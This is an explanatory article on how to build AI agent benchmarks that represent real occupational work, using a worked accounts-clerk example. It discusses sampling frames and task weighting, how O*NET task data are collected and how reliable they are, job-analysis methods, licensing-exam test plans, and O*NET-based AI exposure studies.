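# Building agent evaluations that represent real occupational task distributions

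## What would it take for a benchmark to represent real work?

An AI agent is a system, usually based on a large language model, that works on assignments in several steps using tools such as a browser or a spreadsheet. A benchmark for agents is a fixed set of assignments with a rule for marking the results. Many recent benchmarks take their assignments from paid office work, such as reconciling accounts, answering a customer or repairing software, and the reported score is how often the agent succeeds. Employers, economists and forecasters treat this score as a sign of how much human work AI can do.

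Whether a benchmark score reflects performance in an occupation depends on how the benchmark's makers chose the assignments. They have to start from a defined body of work, draw from it in known proportions, and keep enough of the original difficulty that success on the test resembles success on the job. If they skip those steps, a score of 70% describes only performance on the benchmark's assignments.

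### One job, three tasks

A hypothetical accounts clerk at a small wholesaler spends a 40-hour week writing reminder letters to customers who pay late, compiling a weekly cash report for the owner, and tracing discrepancies between the firm's books and its bank statements. An evaluator tests an agent on many examples of each task.

| Task | Hours a week | Occasions a week | Agent's success rate |
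|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder letters | 4 | 20 | 90% |
| Cash report | 4 | 1 | 90% |
| Tracing discrepancies | 32 | 20 | 30% |

The mean of the three success rates is (90 + 90 + 30) / 3 = 70%, which counts each task equally. An owner who pays the clerk by the hour will care more about the average weighted by hours, which is (4 × 90 + 4 × 90 + 32 × 30) / 40 = 42%. If the clerk instead spent 32 hours on letters and four on discrepancies, the same success rates would give a weighted average of 84%.

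Even the 42% depends on the agent doing equally well on short and long discrepancies. If the six it solves each week (30% of 20) are all half-hour slips, such as a transposed digit, they fill three of the 32 hours, and the agent's share of the whole week drops to about a quarter.

Share of tasks and share of working time also differ in a real occupation, massage therapy. One widely used scheme counts a task as exposed to AI if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, at equal quality. With less central tasks counting half, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, including drawing up treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients elsewhere. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* that these tasks take up 16% of working time. They derived that figure from workers' reports of how often they do each task and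 a language model's judgements about which tasks take longer, not from direct measurement. A low share is plausible, though, because massage therapists almost certainly spend most of the day giving massages.

### Population, frame, coverage and weights

Survey statisticians have terms for what went wrong with the 70%. The *target population* is the whole body of work that a score is meant to describe. For the clerk's benchmark, it might be this clerk's working year, the work of all accounts clerks in the United States, or office work in general. A set of assignments that represents one of these may represent the others poorly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks each study to state the population, task, organisational setting and AI system for which its findings should hold. This advice is for experiments with human users, but it applies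 to benchmarks with little change. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark of freelance projects, names the remote work economy as its population, so readers know that the score does not describe the work of a salaried clerk or a nurse.

Nobody has a list of everything that accounts clerks did last year, so the evaluator has to draw tasks from a substitute, such as an archive of old files, a freelance marketplace or a government database of occupations. This substitute is called the *sampling frame*. Work that is missing from the frame cannot get into the benchmark. If clerks settle half of all discrepancies by phoning the bank, but the archive holds only documents, even a larger sample from the archive will not include those calls.

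*Coverage* is the share of the target population that the benchmark tests at all. A benchmark with only letters and cash reports covers two of the clerk's three tasks but only eight of the 40 hours. Because it doesn't test discrepancies, an agent that scores 90% on it could be handling anywhere from 18% of the week, if it fails every discrepancy, to 98%, if it solves them all.

How representative a benchmark appears depends largely on what one counts. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as the percentage of branches in a tree of occupations that benchmark examples reach. Across 43 agent benchmarks, it reports 56.5% coverage for work domains, which would match 13 of the tree's 23 top-level job families. This kind of measure gives legal work the same coverage whether there is one contract-review exercise or a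 thousand.

That is why a benchmark needs *weights* as well as coverage, to set how much each task counts in the total. Analysts can weight by time, frequency, importance or pay, and they disagree about which is best. But they can't leave weights out, because a plain average gives every task the same weight. A benchmark with 50 letter tasks and five discrepancy tasks would then give letters ten times the weight of discrepancies, whether or not its makers thought about it.

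The next step is to choose tasks from the frame. In a probability sample, every task has a known chance of selection, so the evaluator can correct the proportions afterwards. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that benchmark makers are well placed to do this because they decide which tasks to run and grade, whereas pollsters depend on people agreeing to answer. The paper also examines a collection of chatbot conversations that were graded by their users and gathered without a probability design. The average satisfaction score was off by about as much as in a typical opt-in online poll. Adding conversations narrowed the margin of error without reducing this error, so the 95% intervals missed the true value far more than 5% of the time.

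*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks of all kinds, found that only 7.0% relied on random sampling alone, while 27.0% used at least some convenience sampling, which means taking what is easy to get. Another 7.7% took all their tasks from a single earlier benchmark. Random sampling does not correct a bad sampling frame, and a carefully hand-picked set may work well for finding an agent's weak spots, but the average score on such a set does not estimate performance on tasks outside it.

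### What O*NET contains

The usual frame for work in the United States is O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations. O*NET has 1,016 occupational titles and collects detailed data on 923 of them; the rest include military occupations and catch-all categories whose names end in "all other". For each of the 923, it lists the occupation's tasks in one-sentence statements. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) counts 18,796 pairs of an occupation and a task in release 30.2, or about 20 per occupation, and most current research uses that figure. The August 2026 release has slightly more, with 18,838 listed in O*NET's *Task Statements*.

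Most of the statements have ratings on three scales, which O*NET compiles from surveys of workers and occupational experts. Importance runs from 1 to 5. Relevance is the percentage of respondents who say the task is part of their job. Frequency has seven steps, from yearly or less to hourly or more. O*NET labels a task *core* if its relevance is at least 67% and its mean importance is at least 3, and *supplemental* otherwise. O*NET's *Task Ratings* covers 911 occupations.

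In O*NET's entry for *Accountants and Auditors*, for example, "Prepare adjusting journal entries" has an importance of 81 out of 100 and counts as core. Reviewing taxpayers' accounts and auditing them also has an importance of 81 but is supplemental, which under the rule must mean that too few accountants do it for it to count as core. Four newer statements, including "Process invoices for payment", have no ratings yet. An evaluator who wants to weight accountants' tasks by importance therefore has to make up a rating for processing invoices or leave that task out.

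The database records how often workers do a task but not how long the task takes each time, so we can't get hours worked on each task directly from the database.

"Prepare adjusting journal entries" is an *O\*NET task*, a general description of a recurring duty. A *task instance* is one occasion when someone performs that duty. For example, an accountant at a furniture importer notices on 31 December that the December electricity bill has not arrived, estimates it from November's, and books the cost in the right year. A *benchmark task* is an assignment that an evaluator writes so that an agent can attempt similar work, with inputs, tools and an expected output. It might consist of a spreadsheet, a note saying that the electricity bill is missing, and a request for the correct entry. The note removes part of the accountant's work, which was noticing that the bill had not arrived.

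People easily switch between these three senses of "task", and doing so changes the numbers. The clerk has three tasks but 41 instances in a week, and the agent's success rate over instances is (20 × 90 + 1 × 90 + 20 × 30) / 41, or about 61%, which matches neither the 70% nor the 42%. An O*NET task can also cover a huge range of instances. In an example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the third chapter of a particular novel is one instance of the database statement "Write fiction or nonfiction prose."

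*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) shows what it takes to turn task statements into instances on a large scale. The researchers used GPT-4 to screen O*NET tasks and kept those where it expected AI help to save at least 10% of the time. For 6,648 of these tasks, they collected 12,078 written instances, at most two per task. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each instance, and people with experience of the job rated the output, where a score of 7 or more meant it was usable without edits. The design covers about a third of the statements in O*NET, far more than most benchmarks attempt. However, its target population is limited to tasks that GPT-4 had already judged suitable for AI help, and two instances provide little evidence about any single task.

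### From occupations to jobs and wages

O*NET does not itself count how many people work in each occupation, but its codes can be matched to employment data because they extend the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which all federal statistical agencies use. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports employment and pay for about 830 SOC-based occupations, which together held 155.5 million jobs in May 2025 at a mean annual wage of $69,770. By matching the codes, a researcher can find how many people work in the occupation that a task list describes and how much they are paid. O*NET's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 tasks alongside employment of 1,613,400 in 2024 and a median wage of $50,670 in 2025.

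O*NET's occupations don't fully match the official employment and wage statistics. O*NET sometimes divides occupations more finely, so chief sustainability officers have their own entry there but are counted with other chief executives in the employment figures. The "all other" categories have employment figures but no task lists. The wage survey leaves out private households, most of farming and the self-employed, and this last omission matters for a benchmark of freelance work. The official figures also cover only whole occupations, so none of them divides the 1.6 million bookkeeping clerks, or their pay, among the occupation's 28 tasks.

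### Occupations as bundles of tasks

Researchers combine task results into claims about jobs because labour economists have long described jobs as sets of tasks. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, treated work as "a series of tasks to be performed" and asked which of them a computer could do. They called a task routine if a machine could accomplish it by following explicit rules, and nonroutine if people could not spell out the rules well enough to program them. Using US data from 1960 to 1998, they found that computerisation was associated with less human labour in routine tasks and more in nonroutine cognitive ones. Their model could explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998, and almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations, which job titles alone would not show.

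This view treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks, and technology affects the occupation through its effects on those tasks. The view appeals to benchmark builders because they can take an occupation's task list from O*NET, test an agent on each task, and add up the weighted scores to get a single percentage for, say, accountants.

The economists' own model is not a sum, however. In simplified notation it reads:

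output = (routine labour + computers)^(1−β) × (nonroutine labour)^β, with β between 0 and 1.

Computers can replace routine labour one for one, because the two are added together inside the bracket. Nonroutine labour multiplies the result, so without it there is no output, however cheap computers become. If β is one half and computers quadruple the routine input, output doubles, and so does the value of an extra hour of the nonroutine work left in the bundle. Autor and colleagues mention cash machines, which took over many of a bank teller's functions although they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. Their division between routine and nonroutine work is out of date (they gave deciphering handwriting on a cheque as something computers could not do), but the reasoning about bundles does not depend on where the division falls.

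### Three claims that a score might support

Readers use benchmark scores to support three claims: that an agent can do a certain task, that it can do a certain share of an occupation's work, and that the occupation will be automated.

To show that an agent can do a task, an evaluator needs a fair selection of instances, realistic conditions and sound marking. The 90% on reminder letters is this kind of evidence, and an evaluator can get it without knowing what else the clerk does during the week.

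A claim about a share of the work needs all of that for every task that takes up much of the time, plus defensible weights and a frame that omits nothing large. The 42% is a claim of this kind. It also matters whether the agent finishes whole pieces of work or only parts of them. *Remote Labor Index* notes that near-human results on writing, web search and administrative tasks suggest AI could help workers a good deal, but do not measure whether it could complete a whole project, which is what a freelancer's client pays for.

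Whether an occupation will be automated depends on facts that no benchmark contains, such as prices, liability, how firms reorganise, and whether customers buy more once the service gets cheaper. Mouchel and colleagues likewise state that their exposure index, which they describe as a time-weighted measure of where AI is applicable, "is not the share of an occupation that will be automated".

Even on the clerk's letters, the agent's best task, a 90% success rate saves about two hours and 36 minutes of the four hours, rather than three hours and 36 minutes. Nobody knows in advance which two of the 20 letters are wrong, so the clerk has to read them all. At three minutes each that takes an hour, and rewriting the two bad ones takes another 24 minutes. The other 32 hours of the clerk's job go on discrepancies.

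## How do job analysts establish what a job consists of?

The accounts clerk example specified 32 hours of discrepancies. In a real firm, somebody has to find out how the clerk spends the week, and the clerk's manager may well not know. Industrial psychologists call this work *job analysis*, the systematic study of what workers in a job do. Employers and licensing boards use it to design hiring tests, exams and training, and US employers have sometimes had to defend the results in court. AI researchers rarely draw on it. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 core studies of AI's effect on work and found "very little cross-fertilization" with the literature on how to analyse jobs.

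### Lists, incidents and questionnaires

The obvious way to find out what people do at work is to give them a list of tasks and ask which ones they perform. The US Air Force built the best-known programme of this kind, and the approach is named after its software, the Comprehensive Occupational Data Analysis Programs (CODAP). Analysts write several hundred short task statements for a specialty, drawing on manuals and interviews with experienced airmen. Airmen in that specialty then tick the tasks they perform and rate how much time each takes relative to the others. The software divides each rating by the sum of that person's ratings to convert it into a percentage of working time. It then groups people with similar percentages, so analysts can see whether one job title covers several jobs.

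Converting the ratings into percentages can be unreliable because people use the scale differently. Suppose the clerk rates discrepancies 9 on a nine-point scale and the other two tasks 3 each. Discrepancies come out at 9/15, or 60% of the week. For a colleague with an identical week who rates the smaller tasks 1 each, they come out at 9/11, or 82%. The true figure is 80%. Inventories are still among the best methods for breadth, since thousands of people can fill in the same list. However, they reveal little about how tasks depend on one another, and they miss any work left off the list.

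John Flanagan, who directed the US Army Air Forces' aviation psychology programme during the Second World War, described a different method in *The Critical Incident Technique* (1954). Interviewers ask workers or supervisors to recall specific occasions when someone did the job notably well or badly, and to describe what led up to each one, what the person did, and what happened as a result. Analysts then group these incidents by type of behaviour. Flanagan's rule of thumb was to stop collecting when another 100 incidents added only two or three new critical behaviours.

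In one incident from the wholesaler, the clerk might have noticed that a supplier's bank details had changed, phoned the supplier before paying, and stopped a fraud. An inventory would record this only as another instance of "pay invoices". Incidents help show what separates competent work from bad work, and they reveal rare events with large consequences. They are useless for estimating what share of the job each task makes up, because people who remember the fraud forget the 200 ordinary payments.

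Functional job analysis, which Sidney Fine developed at the US Employment Service, describes each task by how the worker deals with data, people and things. The *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, O*NET's predecessor, included these ratings in its occupation codes. The middle digits of a bookkeeper's code, 382, stand for compiling data, taking instructions from people, and operating equipment. Fine also wanted task statements to name the action, the tools, the instructions and the result. A benchmark builder could almost use a statement in this style as an assignment: "Compares ledger entries with the bank statement, using the accounting system and the month-end checklist, to produce a list of unexplained differences." "Prepare adjusting journal entries" omits most of these details, and neither statement includes the hours spent on the task.

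The Position Analysis Questionnaire, which Ernest McCormick and colleagues presented in 1972, does not list job-specific tasks. It describes every job using the same 194 items, which cover matters such as where workers get information, what they decide, and whom they deal with. This makes it possible to compare a butcher with a pilot, but it leaves out what either of them produces. When Arvey and Begalla applied the questionnaire to homemakers in 1975, the closest match was a police patrol officer. The match makes some sense, since both deal with other people's emergencies, but their tasks are too different for one group's work to serve as a test of the other.

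### Watching people work

All of these methods depend on what people report from memory. Analysts can instead observe the work or have people record it as it happens.

In work sampling, an observer notes what a worker is doing at randomly chosen moments, and the share of those moments spent on a task estimates its share of the worker's time. If the clerk spends 10% of the week on the cash report, 400 random observations will usually give an estimate between 7% and 13%. A task that fills 1% of the year would turn up about four times, and the annual audit would not turn up at all if the observer came in a different month. The observer can also misjudge which task the worker is doing, since a clerk staring at a screen may be reconciling accounts or reading the news.

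Diaries can record work that people do at home, where observers cannot follow them. Christine Sinsky and colleagues (2016), in *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice*, had observers follow 57 US doctors for 430 hours. The doctors spent 27% of the office day face to face with patients and 49% on electronic records and desk work. Twenty-one of them also kept diaries, which showed another hour or two of such work each night. But filling in a diary is a chore, and people are most likely to skip it on their busiest days.

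Software logs need no effort from the worker and can run for years. They record clicks and open files, so they are most complete for work done inside one program. The clerk's log would show the ledger and the bank statement open side by side. It would miss the phone call to the bank, and 20 minutes of hard thought would look the same as 20 minutes at lunch. A benchmark built from logs has the same gaps. It probably overstates how much of the job an agent can do, because the work that logs capture is also the easiest to automate.

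Direct measurement gives the best evidence of how workers spend their time, but it is expensive and needs each firm's consent, so researchers who want data on the whole economy have to use surveys. In their 2010 review of O*NET, the National Academies said they knew of no close substitute for the database as a source on what American workers do.

### How O*NET collects its task ratings

O*NET combines a task inventory for each occupation with questionnaires that are the same for every job. Its contractor, RTI International, samples workplaces from a commercial list of roughly 18 million in the US, favouring industries where the occupation is common. A caller finds a contact at each workplace, and the contact lists the employees in the relevant occupations. RTI picks some of them at random, and the contact gives them the questionnaires, with ten dollars in each paper packet.

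Each worker gets one of three general questionnaires and a task questionnaire, which defines the occupation and lists its tasks. Workers mark whether each task is relevant and, if so, rate how often they do it and how important it is. They can also write in missing tasks. O*NET drafts each task list from internet sources and revises it in later rounds, partly using these write-ins. It aims for 20 respondents to each general questionnaire and accepts 15. Because every worker also answers the task questionnaire, an occupation completed this way should have task ratings from at least 45 people, or about 60 if the survey meets its target.

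For occupations that are small, new or hard to find, O*NET uses occupational experts, often from the membership lists of professional associations. An expert needs at least one year working in the occupation, five years as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and some experience of it in the past six months. By the end of 2022, O*NET had completed 553 occupations with experts, using an average of about 27 per occupation. In O*NET's *Task Statements* file, for example, the data on survey researchers' tasks come from 25 or 26 experts. Because these experts are not a random sample of the workforce, O*NET reports unweighted averages of their answers. It has been using experts more because workplaces have become harder to recruit.

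In 2020–2022, 39% of eligible workplaces took part in O*NET's survey, and 48% of the eligible workers in them replied, for an overall response rate of about 19%. Over the whole period from 2001, the rates were 68% and 63%. O*NET adjusts its weights for differences in industry, region and workplace size, but this doesn't help if people too busy to answer have different jobs from those who do answer.

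Some workers have no chance of selection, because the sampled industries need to include only half of an occupation's workforce. O*NET tested this rule on 18 occupations by cutting the data from at least 80% coverage to 50%, and the averages showed no systematic change. This suggests that leaving out the removed workers doesn't bias the averages, but the test couldn't measure the effect of leaving out workers who were never in the data.

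The importance scale has five points: not important, somewhat important, important, very important and extremely important. A typical item, from the U.S. Department of Labor's *Establishment Work Activities Questionnaire* (2025) for nurses, reads "How important is getting information to the performance of your current job?" The frequency scale for tasks has seven points, which run from once a year at most to at least once an hour. "Daily" is the fifth point and "several times daily" is the sixth. The clerk writes 20 letters and traces 20 discrepancies a week, or four of each per day. Both tasks are therefore rated "several times daily", although one takes four hours a week and the other takes 32.

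### How far to trust the ratings

Average ratings are less precise when few people respond. According to O*NET, an average from 15 to 25 respondents typically has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.6 on a five-point scale and plus or minus 0.9 on a seven-point scale. Task ratings from the full worker survey have more respondents and should be more precise, but ratings from experts may well have intervals this wide. A task with an average importance of 3.2 could then easily have a true average below the 3.0 cutoff that helps separate core from supplemental tasks. Evaluators who include only core tasks in a benchmark treat this cutoff as exact, but they could account for the uncertainty by using the intervals and low-precision flag that O*NET publishes with its task ratings.

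The wording of the scales is a harder problem because a larger sample doesn't fix it. The National Research Council's *The Data Collection Program* (2010) pointed out that "somewhat" and "very important" are undefined, so raters apply their own standards. The task scales have no concrete examples to show what each rating means. Other O*NET scales do, but respondents in early tests found many of the examples unfamiliar, and the council noted that the examples mixed up how hard an activity is with how specialised it is. One example of a high level of "identifying objects, actions, and events" was determining how a virus reacts to a new drug. The 2025 questionnaire for nurses still includes it, though with clearer labels for low, moderate and high complexity.

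*The O-NET content model* (Handel, 2016) similarly finds the database's scope and sampling impressive but identifies gaps, duplication, and wording that is often vague or too complex. It also reports that O*NET scores correlate sensibly with wages, so the data are clearly not just noise. They may be good enough to rank occupations but too rough to set the proportions of tasks in a test.

Task statements also differ widely in how much work they cover. One statement for survey researchers covers interviews, questionnaires, focus groups, market surveys, opinion polls, literature reviews and file reviews. Another covers only monitoring a survey's progress. An evaluator who writes one benchmark task per statement gives all seven research methods combined the same share of the benchmark as monitoring progress.

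O*NET's task lists can also be out of date. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) describes O*NET's updates as infrequent. According to O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance*, new data from workers and experts arrived for about 100 occupations in most years up to August 2024. At that rate, updating all 923 occupations takes around nine years, so a task list could easily predate the use of language models in offices. Updates have since become faster, and O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) lists fresh task ratings for 205 occupations in the August 2026 release. O*NET's yearly summary shows all 923 occupations as updated in 2025, but that count includes many kinds of data, and new job titles do not make a task list current. Anyone using the frame should check the date on each occupation's ratings.

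The council saw the slow cycle as part of a trade-off. With a fixed budget, O*NET can have more respondents per occupation, more finely divided occupations, or more frequent updates, but improving one means cutting back on the others. Job adverts are a plentiful and recent alternative source, but Putka and colleagues warn that they are closer to marketing than to a description of the job, and that employers follow no common standard in writing them.

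Workers describe their tasks fairly consistently. Erich Dierdorff and Mark Wilson (2003) pooled 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability*. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency between raters, specific tasks averaged .77 and general work activities about .6. This favours asking people about specific tasks, such as "reconciling bank statements", over general activities, such as "processing information".

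Consistent answers can still be wrong. Frederick Morgeson and Michael Campion (1997), in *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis*, list 16 ways job analysis can go wrong. Some are social, such as conforming to colleagues or making the job sound grander than it is. Others come from the limits of memory and attention, such as being overloaded by a long questionnaire or letting a general impression of the job influence every rating. Morgeson and Campion took much of the list from general research on human judgement, so it is more useful for identifying what might go wrong than for estimating how large the errors are. Several of these errors would make raters agree more. For example, if every accountant overstates the advisory side of the job and plays down the data entry, their ratings will be highly reliable but inaccurate.

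Experts still disagree about whom to ask. Handel told the National Research Council that workers know their own jobs best, while Harvey, another specialist, told it that workers "arguably represent among the least-credible sources". Handel seems to be right about concrete tasks, because an outsider has little idea what a clerk does in an afternoon. Ratings of importance deserve less trust, because the people answering have a stake in the result.

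### Same title, different job

O*NET publishes one profile per occupation, with no separate figures for groups such as small firms or junior staff, partly to protect confidentiality and partly because the samples are too small. Yet Putka and colleagues count more than 57,000 jobs in its 900-odd occupations, so each task list covers about 60 jobs on average.

David Autor and Michael Handel's *Putting Tasks to the Test* (2013) used a national survey that asked individual workers about tasks such as solving problems, reading long documents, repeating short tasks and doing physical work. The answers varied substantially among people in the same occupation, and those with different tasks tended to earn different wages. Random error in the answers would not produce this pattern in wages, so at least part of the variation must be real.

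A benchmark based on the average job may therefore not match any worker's actual job. Suppose two clerks have the same title, but one spends 32 hours a week on discrepancies and the other spends 32 hours on letters. With the success rates from the earlier example, the agent's time-weighted score is 42% for the first clerk's job and 84% for the second's, so their employers would draw opposite conclusions about buying the agent. An occupational profile would average the two clerks' weeks and give a score of 63%, which is 21 points too high for the first clerk and 21 points too low for the second.

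In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor asked for public comment on modernising O*NET (*Modernizing Federal Workforce Information Tools*, 2026). The career counsellors' association, NCDA (2026), replied asking for data on variation between jobs. It also wanted each figure to be labelled with its source, date and method, so that users can tell survey answers from signals from job adverts or AI.

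More detailed task lists would still leave out part of what employers pay for. Psychologists distinguish task performance from contextual performance, such as helping a colleague or putting in extra effort when something goes wrong. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect contextual performance less, and suspect that studies based on tasks alone have overstated how much of a job AI can do.

### The licensing exam as a precedent

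A licensing board has a problem much like a benchmark builder's, because it has to judge from a few hours of testing whether a candidate is fit for a whole occupation. Boards usually start with a *practice survey*, before anyone writes questions. A panel of practitioners lists the activities of the job, and a large sample of workers reports how often they do each one and how much it matters. The board then turns the answers into a content outline that sets how much of the exam goes to each area.

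Turning two ratings into one weight takes some care. Kane, Kingsbury and colleagues (1989), in *Combining Data on Criticality and Frequency in Developing Test Plans*, proposed multiplying them:

weight of an activity ∝ frequency × criticality

Suppose a nurse gives routine medicines 20 times a shift, with a criticality of 2, and responds to a cardiac arrest once in 20 shifts, with a criticality of 4. Multiplying frequency per shift by criticality gives 40 and 0.2, so cardiac arrests would get half a percent of the exam. Frequency dominates the product because it varies by a factor of 400, while criticality varies only by a factor of two. Kane and colleagues therefore adjust the scales so that each rating has the influence the board intends. If frequency is compressed so that it also varies by a factor of two, the activities get equal weight. Somebody still has to decide how much rare emergencies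 should count, because the survey only supplies the ratings.

The National Council of State Boards of Nursing repeats its survey every three years for the NCLEX-RN, the exam that registered nurses must pass in the United States. It surveys newly licensed nurses, since the exam is meant to show who is ready to start work, and a ward manager's week would be the wrong target population. Past rounds asked how often nurses had performed each activity on their last day at work, which is easier to answer than a question about a typical week. After its 2021 practice analysis, the council set these proportions for exams from April 2023 to March 2026:

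| Content area | Share of exam (each ±3 points) |
|---|---|
| Management of care | 18% |
| Pharmacological and parenteral therapies | 16% |
| Physiological adaptation | 14% |
| Safety and infection prevention and control | 13% |
| Reduction of risk potential | 12% |
| Health promotion and maintenance | 9% |
| Psychosocial integrity | 9% |
| Basic care and comfort | 9% |

These percentages are shares of the exam, not of a nurse's working time. Basic care surely takes more than 9% of many shifts. The outline suits a body whose job is to protect patients. A forecaster interested in labour time would need to draw a different outline from the same survey.

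### Why an agent needs a broader test

The practice survey gives the exam *content validity*, which is evidence that the test's contents are a fair sample of the job's. Experts usually judge it. In a common procedure from C. H. Lawshe's *A Quantitative Approach to Content Validity* (1975), each member of a panel says whether an item is essential to the job. The item scores (n − N/2) / (N/2), where n is the number who say yes and N is the size of the panel, so with a panel of ten, nine yes votes give a score of 0.8 and five give zero. An outline of the whole job has to come first because the formula applies only to items already on the test, and a benchmark made up entirely of reminder letters could get the top score on every item.

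Content validity also applies more narrowly than people tend to assume. The US government's 1978 guidelines on employee selection accept it as support for a typing test for typists, because typing is part of the job, but not for a test of intelligence or judgement. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. It warns that a benchmark may sample a small part of an occupation but carry the name of the whole profession.

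The nursing exam is itself a small sample. A candidate can finish after 85 questions, 15 of which are unscored trial questions, so about 11 of the remaining 70 concern medicines, though nurses handle hundreds of drugs. The board can accept this because candidates have also completed a nursing programme with supervised work on real patients. It can also rely on what is known about people. Someone who calculates a dose correctly for one drug can generally do it for another. The exam doesn't need to test whether candidates can remember what a patient said an hour ago or notice that the bed is empty, because nearly every adult who gets through nursing school can.

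For an agent, each of those assumptions needs evidence. It may have seen near-copies of the exam questions in training, it has not worked a supervised year on a ward, and it may fail in different ways from a person. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants in which GPT-4 improved work on a set of product-development tasks. On another business problem, chosen to lie beyond the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Current models are far stronger and might well solve that problem, but the important finding for test design is that the consultants had difficulty telling the two kinds of task apart.

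The best counterargument is that models do show something like general ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, found that a single dimension accounts for most of the variation in language models' scores across standard benchmarks. So a model that beats other models at reminder letters will probably beat them at discrepancies too. This helps a buyer choose between models, but the clerk's employer also needs to know whether the better model solves 30% of discrepancies or 90%, which the ranking doesn't show.

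Agents don't get tired, so an evaluator can give an agent thousands of questions in a day, while a nursing board can give a candidate perhaps 150. The evaluator therefore has much less excuse for testing a few tasks and assuming how the agent would do on the rest.

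## What do O*NET-based exposure studies measure, and where do they fail?

Writing and marking tests for every task in an occupation is expensive, so in most research on AI and work, a person or a language model instead reads O*NET's task statements and judges whether AI could help with each one. Economists call the result an *exposure* score. Of the 19 core studies that Putka and colleagues reviewed, 16 used O*NET data.

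### From 47% to 9%

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne set the pattern for these studies with *The Future of Employment*, first circulated in 2013. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine O*NET ratings of things that were hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and occupations with a probability above 70% accounted for 47% of US jobs. Frey and Osborne estimated only what would be technically possible over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", but many readers took the 47% as a forecast of job losses.

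Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but in an international survey of adults' skills, only 24% of these clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face dealings. Arntz and colleagues used the survey to relate workers' own tasks to the Frey–Osborne probabilities, then predicted a probability for each worker. The predicted probability was above 70% for only 9% of US workers.

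The drop shows how much the estimate depends on the unit of analysis, but it doesn't show that 9% is correct. Arntz and colleagues' predictions are still based on the same 70 hand-made labels. Regression predictions also cluster around the average, which by itself leaves fewer people above a high cutoff.

### How the Eloundou scheme works

Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated tasks instead of occupations and asked about speed instead of automation. They used the test from the massage therapy example, which is whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes at equal quality. The rater gives each task one of four labels:

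- E0: no exposure. AI can't halve the time, or can do so only by lowering the quality.
- E1: direct exposure. A language model in an ordinary chat window can halve the time.
- E2: exposure with added software. The chat window isn't enough, but software built on the model could halve the time.
- E3: exposure with images. The time halves only if the model can also work with pictures.

For the accounts clerk, writing reminder letters would probably be E1. Tracing discrepancies might be E2, because the model would need access to the ledger and the bank's records. Reading photographed receipts could be E3, and carrying a parcel to the post office is E0.

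An E1 task scores 1, an E0 task scores 0, and E2 and E3 tasks get half credit. The occupation's score is

β = (share of tasks in E1) + δ × (share of tasks in E2 or E3), with δ = ½.

Core tasks count twice as much as supplemental ones. Suppose an occupation has ten core tasks, with two in E1, four in E2 and four in E0. Its score is 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.4. The score would be 0.2 if E2 tasks got no credit and 0.6 if they got full credit.

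Eloundou and colleagues had human annotators label 2,087 of O*NET's detailed work activities and some of its tasks, and had GPT-4 label all 19,265 tasks. They estimated that a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15% of US workers' tasks, and that added software would raise this to between 47% and 56%. These are shares of tasks, whereas Frey and Osborne's 47% was a share of jobs. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), the most widely cited result is that 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half.

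All of these numbers come from judgements about one-sentence descriptions. Nobody gave GPT-4 a ledger and timed an accountant with and without its help.

### The half credit

A task gets half credit if speeding it up takes more than the chat window, often software that nobody has built yet. In November 2026, Mouchel and colleagues tested how much the half credit matters by having seven newer models relabel the tasks and recalculating the results with different values of δ. The table shows how many millions of US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5.

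| Credit for E2 and E3 (δ) | GPT-4's 2023 labels | New models' 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

Under the 2023 labels, moving from no credit to full credit increases the number of exposed workers more than thirteenfold. The new labels count more exposed workers than the 2023 labels when the credit is one half or less, and fewer when it is three quarters or more. GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in E2 or E3 and 13.5% in E1. The seven newer models put between 12% and 24% in E2 or E3, and six of them put more than 13.5% in E1.

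With a credit of one half or more, the choice of credit affects the level of exposure but leaves occupations in roughly the same order. In that range, a version of the new index that Mouchel and colleagues fitted to usage data has a rank correlation of 0.92 with the 2023 scores. At zero credit, the correlation is only 0.54.

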